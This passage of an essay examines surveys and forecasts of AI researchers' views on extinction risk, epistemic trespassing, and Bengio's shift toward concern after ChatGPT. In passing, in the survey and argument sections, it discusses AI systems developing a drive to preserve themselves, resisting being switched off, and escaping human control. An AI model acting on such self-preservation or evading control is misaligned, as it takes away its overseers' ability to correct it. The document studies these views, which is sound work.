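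Grace's team showed respondents Russell's argument about machines with badly specified goals and asked whether it pointed at an important problem. Eleven per cent said it was not a real problem and 19% said it was not an important one. Another 31% called it moderately important, 34% important, and 5% among the most important problems in the field. So 70% of these practitioners thought the problem was at least moderately important, a year after Popular Science had assured its readers that genuine AI researchers were not worried.

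The next question produced the best evidence for the other side. Asked how valuable it was to work on this problem now, compared with other problems in AI, 41% of respondents said less valuable and 22% said much less valuable. Only about 8% thought it was more valuable. Most respondents therefore agreed with Ng about what a researcher should be doing in 2016, though most also agreed with Russell that there was a problem to solve.

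Alexander found this combination hard to understand, because a real chance that powerful AI would be hostile seemed to him a reason to put the problem near the top of the list. He compared the respondents to people who accept that their spare money would do more good if they gave it to the poor, but keep it because giving it away would be a lot of work and make them look weird. That may be true of some respondents, but a researcher could also have answered this way without contradiction. The value of working on a problem depends on whether anyone can make progress, and in 2016 someone might reasonably have thought that the machines were too primitive to learn from. Respondents did not have to explain their answers, so the survey does not show whether they were embarrassed to work on the problem or thought it was too early.

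### Asking about extinction

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 738 researchers in 2022, a response rate of 17%, and from 2,778 in 2023, a rate of 15%. All had recently published at leading AI venues. The definition of human-level AI was more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's because it required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

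All respondents answered a general question about the long-run effect of such machines, assuming they would exist one day. The team also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, to see how much the wording mattered. These are the results for 2023.

| What respondents gave a probability for | People answering | Gave at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction, assuming human-level AI exists | 2,704 | 38% |
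| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 51% |
| The same outcome from AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The median answer was 5% to the general question, and 5% or 10% to the direct ones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reuses the question about future AI advances and reports that the 2023 answers to it had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is over three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Both figures are accurate, so someone can make the field sound frightened by quoting the mean or calm by quoting the median.

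The answers are not fully consistent. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind, yet slightly more people gave it at least a 10% chance. The two questions went to different people and the small gap could be chance, but it suggests that few respondents had a settled number in mind. Respondents were even less consistent about dates. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but it did not give a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation until 2116, although the two achievements sound almost the same.

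Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a more basic objection from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI. He was one of roughly 20,000 researchers Grace's team invited to take the survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He said many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that a machine able to outperform people at everything would arrive, an assumption not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

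Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies only to the general question. The three direct questions ask about future AI advances or advanced AI systems without telling respondents to suppose that human-level AI will exist. If the assumption had inflated the figures, the direct questions should have produced lower ones, but they produced higher ones. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. A respondent who has never thought about extinction may well type 5 when asked for a percentage, meaning "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". That would still be evidence against the claim that practitioners ruled extinction out, though it would be poor evidence that the true risk is 5%.

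Like Dreyfus's response to Müller and Bostrom, his refusal shows that a survey's results can leave out people who reject its questions. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this problem by paying participants and revealing little about the subject in the invitation. In 2023, 95% of those who took part finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so it is unlikely that people already committed to worrying about AI dominated the sample. However, 85% of the people invited did not take part, and the views of most of them are unknown.

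Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also told Scientific American that the team had left out the leading AI ethics conferences and that busy senior people were less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes, but they have no comparable answer to the criticism about ethics conferences. Some critics also mistrusted the survey because its funders support work on existential risk. This funding is a reason to examine the questions closely, as Dietterich did, but it doesn't show that anyone distorted the answers.

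The surveys show little sign of panic in the field by 2023. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT and many leading researchers signed the extinction statement between the two surveys. The median estimate of that chance was 5% in 2016 and stayed there. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

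The share of AI researchers who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. By 2023, 54% called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But researchers still did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than those other problems.

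Teams unconnected to AI Impacts have also found a divided field. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues summarise, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Of the 6,323 people in the target population, 327 took part. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where people would "land with AI in the end", and 17% were pessimistic. In a 2019 survey, machine learning researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2%, lower than in any of Grace's surveys.

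### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why people who do similar work disagree so much, which none of these polls explains. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. He asked how well they knew various ideas from machine learning and AI safety, and how far they agreed with common objections to worrying about AI.

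Their answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off an AI that misbehaved. Those who thought of advanced AI as an agent tended to think that it would develop a drive to preserve itself and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Schmidt's remark about people turning the computers off fits the first cluster, and Bostrom's paperclip system fits the second.

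Field found that many practitioners did not know the ideas they were disagreeing about. Instrumental convergence is one of the two claims about goals on which Bostrom's argument rests, but 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract overstates this ignorance. It gives 21% as the share who had heard of the idea, but in the results that is the share who knew it fairly well or better. Those who knew more were less inclined to treat AI as a mere tool. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

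Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, not disagreement with it. If so, some practitioners who dismissed Bostrom had never encountered his argument. But the evidence is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and denying that catastrophic risks were overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation also doesn't show whether familiarity or concern came first. About a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety and would both know its vocabulary and worry about catastrophe, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

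Field's own experiment also counts against the explanation. He gave each participant a short text to read, in some cases an excerpt by Russell about the danger and in others a magazine article that didn't mention it, and then asked the same questions again. Opinions hardly changed. Participants read only one short text, and only 87 people reached this stage, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, Russell's excerpt might have been expected to change opinions more.

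Some of the results also support the sceptics. The most worried participants knew slightly less than the others about the harder parts of machine learning. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two statements are consistent, and some participants must have agreed with both, as LeCun might have done in 2015.

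### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London (UCL) instead let AI researchers name their own worries. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report surveying more than 4,000 researchers, in what they believe is the largest survey of its kind. The survey took place in the summer of 2024, according to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the project. One question was "What worries you most about AI?"

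In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". She read and classified the 3,718 answers. The greatest worry people named most often was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk came to 3.4% and the alignment and control of AI to 4.0%, both less than hype (5.1%) and the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%).

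That goes further than her data. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and a near certainty that criminals will misuse it, could easily answer "criminals". Karanam knows how many people put existential risk first, but not how many were concerned about it. Etzioni had made a similar mistake when he asked about dates and reported the answers as if they were about danger. Her figures do show that few practitioners name extinction as the main problem with AI when asked an open question, which avoids Dietterich's complaint because it doesn't suggest an answer.

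Grace points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for hers, and that it does not appear to report any effort to measure whether its respondents were typical. She has an obvious interest in the comparison, but response rates matter, especially when one survey is used to correct the impression left by another.

Tech Brew (2025) reports that, in the UCL study, researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely to favour developing it fast and to see more benefits than risks. This contradicts the assumption, made by many people on both sides, that those who expect powerful AI are those who fear it.

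More recent work has not replaced these surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute began putting questions to a panel of experts in 2025, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median member expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This is a forecast of how much AI will matter, and people who fear AI could make it as easily as people who welcome it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compared the answers of 241 AI models with those of human researchers, but still took the human answers from Grace's survey of October 2023. AI has advanced enormously since that survey, so practitioners' opinions may have changed.

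In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), however, 25 leading researchers from universities and the companies with the most advanced systems disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was, when it might come and how dangerous it would be. The interviewers asked about machines that do AI research themselves, the step that Good expected to start such an explosion.

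### Impatience with other people's fears

In a 2023 survey, Grace's team asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven per cent said almost entirely, 44% said to a large extent, and 17% said not much or hardly at all. A majority of the researchers therefore accepted something like the diagnosis Brooks had made eight years earlier.

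In the same survey, most respondents gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction or something comparably bad. Evidently, practitioners can think both that the public is confused about AI and that AI might be catastrophic. The exasperation that journalists recorded in 2015 was probably sincere and widely shared, but it was directed at other people's reasons for worrying, and Sofge and others mistook it for a view on whether there was anything to worry about.

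The second premise is true if it means only that most practitioners were not alarmed. In 2016 most of them thought other work more valuable, and in 2023 35% wanted AI to progress more slowly while 39% wanted it to go faster. But the outsider argument works only if practitioners thought the danger negligible, since otherwise deferring to them is no reason to ignore a warning about it. No poll has found agreement on that. Bostrom had claimed that catastrophe was plausible, not certain, and anyone who deferred to the median researcher in Grace's surveys would have had to take seriously a chance of about one in twenty.

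## Does building AI make someone an authority on its long-term danger?

The outsider argument's third premise is that building AI is the relevant expertise for judging whether superintelligence is dangerous. Even if every poll had found practitioners unworried, listeners would still have needed a reason to accept this premise. Hardly anyone who used the argument defended it, perhaps because it resembles good everyday advice, such as asking an electrician about wiring.

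A judgement about superintelligence depends on at least four questions: what current systems can do, how fast they will improve, how a far more capable system would behave, and how society would respond to it. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it well takes evidence or skills from more than one field. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. A geologist is an authority on only part of that question and can still get the answer wrong.

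### What building AI teaches

Practitioners are the best authorities on what current systems can do, because they get feedback. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, summarised research showing that experts judge best when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who programs a robot arm to put a part in a box has all these advantages, and learns within seconds whether the program works. Brooks therefore knew far better than Musk or Hawking what a robot could do in 2014, and journalists were right to ask him.

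Practitioners have a smaller advantage in judging how fast AI will improve. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People predict grind fairly well. Video game companies, for example, often miss their release dates, but seldom by an absurd margin. Nobody can predict when an insight will come. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was still unproved when they wrote. They pointed out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve such a problem. Practitioners can often say how much grind remains with the methods in use, but not when someone will think of a better method or which neglected one will turn out to work. Many of Selman's colleagues, despite decades of experience, had given up on the neural networks that then transformed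 their field.

Nobody in 2015 had a superintelligence to experiment on, so no practitioner had feedback on how one would behave. Building AI still helped a little, because someone who trains programs knows how far a program's behaviour can drift from what its designer intended, as OpenAI's researchers found with their boat-racing game. That experience supports Bostrom, but the same person may also have good grounds to doubt that any real system would pursue a single fixed goal as his paperclip system does. Decision theory, economics and philosophy also study how an agent with given goals would act, and an AI researcher may not have studied any of them. Practitioners could contribute arguments to this debate, but they had no private evidence that would settle it.

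Experience building AI helps least with predicting how society would respond. People who study companies and governments are better placed to judge whether a company would withdraw a profitable system that behaved oddly, or whether rival governments would agree on limits. Schmidt was partly predicting society's response when he said people would notice a hostile computer and turn it off. So was Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics when he said people would always be in charge of their technology.

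The third premise is therefore strongest on the question of what the machines of 2015 could do. That question matters least to the outsider argument, because Bostrom and the practitioners hardly disagreed about it.

### Trespassers on both sides

Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespasser" for someone who is competent in one field and passes judgement in another without the evidence or skills it requires. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then promoted very large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and the common cold. Medical researchers tested this and did not find the effects he claimed.

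Hawking was speaking only partly outside his field. He and his co-authors wrote that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does, which a physicist is qualified to say. When he told the BBC that such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster, he was making a claim about computer science. Musk had gone further outside his expertise by calling AI probably the biggest threat to human existence, since that involves comparing it with every other threat.

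A trespasser might reply that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that the evidence they already have is conclusive, or that their skills carry over to the other field. Ballantyne expects the last reply to be among the most common, and is cautious about it. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys fired a BB gun at an underwater target. Those who had first been told how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. So knowledge can carry over when someone understands a principle that applies to both situations. Cosmology and rocket engineering offer no obvious principle of this kind about the goals of machines, and a trespasser with the right skills would still lack the other field's evidence.

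AI practitioners also speak outside their field. When Etzioni scorned the idea of regulating AI, he was giving an opinion on law and public policy, and building AI had not trained him in either. He might have been right, but a reader who discounts Musk for speaking outside his field should discount Etzioni's remark for the same reason.

Bostrom's case is less clear. Ballantyne counts a claim of the form "if another field shows this, then that follows" as part of the speaker's own field. Much of Bostrom's book takes this form, because it is about what a superintelligence would do if one existed. But his claim that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility depends on facts about AI, and for that claim he needed help from people who knew the technology.

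Ballantyne separates investigating a question from holding a confident opinion about it. He concludes that trespassers who lack part of the evidence should be less sure of themselves, but he does not ask them to keep quiet. This is a fair criticism of Musk, but it does not support the opposite opinion, because a badly formed belief may still be true. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they have a good sense of how and to whom they should defer. Hawking came closer to meeting this condition in *The Independent*, where he wrote with Stuart Russell, than in his BBC interview.

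The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently. A person can acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with those who do the work. Collins, who was not a physicist, acquired it among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. Interactional expertise would not have enabled Bostrom to build a neural network, but it would have helped him notice when an argument depended on a mistake about one, and he had done some of the reading and questioning needed to acquire it. Musk had plenty of opportunity to acquire it at OpenAI, though his talk of demons showed little sign of it. Hawking's short public statements don't show whether he had it.

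AI researchers can't assess the arguments about superintelligence without knowing what they are. Most participants in Field's survey did not know the idea of instrumental convergence. Those researchers could contribute to AI and still be new to the debate about its dangers.

### How a layperson can choose

Most newspaper readers cannot work out who has which kind of expertise. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can reasonably use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what qualifications and ratings each has, whether either has a stake in the answer, and how often each has been right before.

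Journalists who used the outsider argument relied mainly on qualifications and agreement among experts, but they could also have looked at the arguments. Goldman thinks a layperson can learn something from a debate without following every technical step. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's points and gets no rebuttal in return, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though a polished debater can create the same impression without knowing more. Schmidt did poorly by this test because he proposed switching the machine off without addressing the answer Bostrom had published two years earlier. Littman did better because he summarised Bostrom's book and gave specific reasons for doubting the intelligence explosion.

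Goldman suggests that an expert's past success may be a layperson's best evidence. In 2001, only someone with specialist knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether it happens. Laypeople can therefore eventually check some claims that only experts could assess at first. They are starting to be able to do this with forecasts about AI.

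### The study Brooks relied on

Armstrong and Sotala mainly studied 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. He and Sotala compared 62 predictions they had labelled "expert" with 33 labelled "non-expert". Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joking claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

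Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded that experts seemed no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive. Rodney Brooks cited this in his 2014 Robohub essay as a sign that everybody was guessing. Yet in the same essay he dismissed the fears of people outside AI and put malevolent AI centuries away.

Brooks's position makes more sense if he was claiming authority about how hard the work was, not about when it would be finished. He thought a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and enough insight into humans to outwit them. He knew from his own work that no robot had any of these, so he was entitled to say that the latest success in labelling photographs did not bring such a machine close. But to say it was centuries away, he had to predict how long people would take to find the missing ideas. His advice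 to relax depended on that prediction, and he had just cited evidence that experts could not make such predictions.

The evidence was faulty because the comparison relied on a misread spreadsheet column, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The column recorded whether a prediction was based on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or an argument. It did not record whether the predictor was an expert, so an expert who gave reasons could be counted as a non-expert. Brooks himself appears in both groups, as do Good, Moravec, Schmidhuber and Kurzweil. Armstrong and Sotala accept that they made a mistake.

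Armstrong later sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", so small differences mean nothing. But after the correction, the groups no longer look alike. Most AI researchers were more cautious than futurists, as Brooks would have expected. People who were neither researchers nor futurists were more cautious still, which does not fit his view that outsiders overestimate AI. The correction also left Brooks without good evidence that everybody was guessing, though it is no evidence that he was doing more than guessing himself. A group's typical forecast does not show how accurate the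 group is. The table shows that AI researchers disagreed with each other, since those outside the general intelligence group were almost as likely to predict a wait of more than 75 years as one of 10 to 25.

### Specialists against generalists

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held between June and October 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts and generalists more directly. The experts specialised in threats such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. The generalists were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. The organisers paid participants to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

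The median expert gave a 6% chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The estimates differed partly because superforecasters doubted that very powerful AI would arrive in time to matter. When asked to assume it would exist by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk.

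Someone who deferred to AI specialists for their knowledge of the subject would therefore have been more worried than someone who deferred to generalists. This is the opposite of what the outsider argument implies, but the specialists may not have been typical of their field. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. About half the experts also dropped out. The organisers classified people by their publications and work history, so an AI specialist in the tournament had not necessarily built AI.

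Estimates this small also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the institute's survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave a median extinction risk roughly a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected, but nobody knows by how much.

Some of the tournament's other questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions, including four about AI's performance. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

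| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

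The specialists did better, which is some support for the third premise on how fast AI will improve over a few years, but they still thought each of these outcomes less likely than not. Both groups overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so the forecasters were not simply pessimistic about all technology.

Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and how much long-term danger they expected. So the specialists' better forecasts of test scores are not a reason to trust their extinction estimate over the superforecasters'.

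AI experts have continued to underestimate progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best system to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems, years ahead of the forecast.

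### How the sceptics' forecasts have fared

Participants in these exercises gave numbers. The practitioners whom journalists quoted in 2014 and 2015 mostly gave impressions, which are harder to score fairly.

Brooks came closest to giving dates. He predicted that AI would, at best, reach a lizard's intentionality within 30 years, by 2044, and that malevolent AI was centuries away. Neither period is over, but this is weak evidence in his favour, because a forecast of "centuries" could turn out wrong at any time and can't be confirmed until centuries have passed.

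Some of Brooks's reasons are easier to check. He wrote that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, did not help a machine explain how it knew something, work out the implications, or consider what would follow if it were false. He said a malevolent AI would need all these abilities. Chatbots built with deep learning now do each of these things in ordinary conversation, though not always correctly. Brooks could reply that they do this without understanding what they say, but he would then have to show that a machine needs that understanding to be dangerous.

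AI has progressed fastest in kinds of work that seemed far beyond the systems of 2015. It now produces original research in mathematics and can carry out long software projects.

In January 2015, Popular Science printed a quotation saying that researchers would be "baffled" if they could build a machine with the intelligence of a mouse in the near future. A mouse can't prove a theorem, but it can find food and avoid cats in an unfamiliar house, which is closer to what Brooks was trying to make robots do. Comparisons with animals are a poor way to forecast AI because they combine abilities that machines acquire at very different times.

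These results show that AI can find proofs and write working programs, but they don't settle whether it has intentions in Brooks's sense, wants anything, or would pursue a goal that nobody gave it. They also provide little evidence about dexterity, which Brooks considered essential. In November 2026, Robohub covered a report that listed embodied AI (AI that acts through a body, such as a robot's) among the field's open grand challenges. Brooks's caution has held up best on robots, the subject he knew from his own work. However, Bostrom's argument requires only a system that pursues a goal effectively, and such a system could hire people or operate other machines instead of using its own hands.

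The people giving the warnings mostly avoided dates, so fewer of their forecasts can be checked. Bostrom guessed that programs would need about another decade to beat the world champion at Go, which was much too long, and leading researchers made similar mistakes. Shane Legg, a practitioner who was worried about AI, expected machines to pass human level in the mid-2020s. They have done so in some intellectual work but not all, which makes his forecast look better so far than Ng's "hundreds or thousands of years". But with enough forecasters, somebody is likely to come close by luck. Good knew at least as much about the computers of 1965 as Legg did about those of 2011, and he wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

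### Rutherford and Szilard

Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, which Dafoe and Russell recounted in MIT Technology Review, is a more dramatic example of an expert's failure. Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms, and within a day Szilard had thought of a way to do it. If a neutron struck an atom and released more than one further neutron, those could strike other atoms in turn, creating a chain reaction. Within a few years, physicists had detailed designs for reactors and bombs.

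Rutherford's case disproves the claim that the leading expert in a field will always know if a breakthrough is close. One example cannot show how often leading experts are wrong, and Dafoe and Russell naturally chose a striking one. It also isn't evidence that outsiders judge better, since Szilard was himself a physicist. Rutherford lacked an idea that nobody had yet had. He knew the methods of 1933 thoroughly, as Brooks knew the robots of 2014, but knowing existing technology gives little warning of a new insight.

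Pauling is an example for the other side, since doctors were right to ignore him on vitamin C. Other cases don't clearly support either side. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known predictions, including those made for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, and the criticisms of Hubert Dreyfus. The conference's organisers hoped a small group could make significant advances in one summer. Dreyfus, a philosopher, argued in the following decades that the field's methods were much less promising than its researchers believed. For a long time he was closer to the truth than they were, but he was an outsider who doubted AI's progress, not one who warned of its power. Comparing such cases, however many there are, doesn't show whether practitioners were right about superintelligence.

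### How much practitioners' calm was worth

Goldman describes a more systematic way to treat an expert's opinion as evidence. The listener compares how likely the expert would be to hold that opinion if it were true with how likely they would be to hold it if it were false. The calculation below applies this comparison to practitioners who were not alarmed, using hypothetical probabilities.

Suppose a listener starts with a 10% belief that the danger is real. If the danger is unreal, a practitioner will be unalarmed with probability 0.9. Suppose also that practitioners could easily miss a real danger, so that even if it is real, a practitioner will be unalarmed with probability 0.6. The listener then learns that a practitioner is unalarmed:

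- danger real and practitioner unalarmed: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- danger unreal and practitioner unalarmed: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- new belief that the danger is real: 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.81) ≈ 0.07

The listener's belief falls from 10% to about 7%. If practitioners would nearly always notice a real danger, and had only a 0.1 probability of being unalarmed by one, the calculation becomes 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.81) and belief falls to about 1% instead. If practitioners would be equally calm whether or not the danger was real, their calm is no evidence and belief stays at 10%.

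How much weight AI practitioners' calm deserved depends on whether they would have noticed the danger. If Bostrom had warned that machines already in laboratories were about to escape human control, practitioners would almost certainly have seen signs of it, and their calm would have been close to decisive evidence against him. But he was warning about a machine far more capable than any they had used. A researcher could have worked on image recognition for years without seeing any evidence of whether Bostrom was right. So 0.6 is a more reasonable estimate than 0.1 for the probability that practitioners would have been calm even if he was right, and it may be too low.

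Asking more practitioners helps only to the extent that they would have noticed different things. With the 0.6 figure, a listener who repeated the calculation for five unalarmed practitioners with independent grounds would end at about 1.4%. But if all five were calm because current systems were limited, the last four would add little. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He argues that a second opinion adds nothing if its holder would be just as likely to agree with the first person whether that person was right or wrong. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even if such agreement sometimes counts for something, it would be a mistake to count all five practitioners as if each had investigated the danger separately.

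The same arithmetic applies to practitioners who were alarmed. With the 0.6 figure, a practitioner would be alarmed with probability 0.4 if the danger was real and 0.1 if it was not. Learning that one was alarmed would raise the listener's belief from 10% to about 31%, a much bigger change than the fall to 7% after learning that one was calm, because alarm is less expected. This assumes the listener picked the practitioner at random. Alexander went looking for researchers who were worried, so each name on his list should count for much less. But anyone who treated Ng's calm as evidence against the danger also had to treat Russell's alarm as evidence for it.

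## The 2023 extinction statement and the researchers who signed it

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton moved from Ng's side of the argument to Russell's. Bengio, of Montreal, and Hinton, who worked at the University of Toronto and at Google, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their research on neural networks. When Martin Ford interviewed the three for his 2018 book, each thought people should be worrying about something other than superintelligence. By the end of May 2023 Bengio and Hinton, but not LeCun, had signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI.

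### Bengio and the machine that could read a paragraph

*Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Bengio, 2016), an interview in MIT Technology Review, is the kind of interview that supported the outsider argument. In its introduction, the magazine mentioned Hawking and Musk, then said that the direst warnings sounded overblown "to many of the people who are actually developing the technology". Bengio agreed. He said that programs did improve themselves by learning, but very slowly, from millions of examples, and in very specialised ways. Machines were still very stupid, he said, and he used to think the field should be called "artificial stupidity". He also said that people ought to be talking about the eventual consequences of AI, though he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

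In the same interview he said he would accept that a machine understood language when someone could give it a paragraph, ask any question about it, and get the kind of reasonable answer a person would give. "We are still far from that," he said.

Two years later he was firmer. In *Architects of Intelligence*, he told Ford that the scenarios Musk and Hawking described were "not realistic" and incompatible with how people built AI. He called them "science fiction as far as I'm concerned" and thought they might be distracting people from killer robots and biased data. He acknowledged that things could be different in a few decades, adding "I have no idea".

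Bengio described his thinking in those years in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023. Human-level AI had seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also assumed that AI so distant would work quite differently from existing programs, which made it difficult to design safety measures in advance. This is close to Ng's reason for not working on the problem. In 2019 Bengio read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* and understood its argument about machines whose goals differ from people's, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course, "somehow looking the other way".

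OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. TIME reported that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to it and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. By his own account, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he had decided that the best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected. They could also usually at least appear to reason, and OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, was visibly better at this.

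Bengio had argued in his own papers that neural networks lacked some of the ingredients of deliberate reasoning. Yet he thought OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental, and had only used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. He had also spent over two years on a new training method that might supply the missing ingredients. If scale alone had achieved this much, and researchers like him were already working on the rest, his old estimate of "decades to centuries" was wrong. He changed it to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

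His view of the danger itself changed more slowly. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He explained his decision in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, and said he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He still worried mainly about how people would use AI. He wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, but that malicious or careless people were likely to do very dangerous things with such tools. He also wrote that he disagreed with much of what others had written about existential risk. By August he had read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

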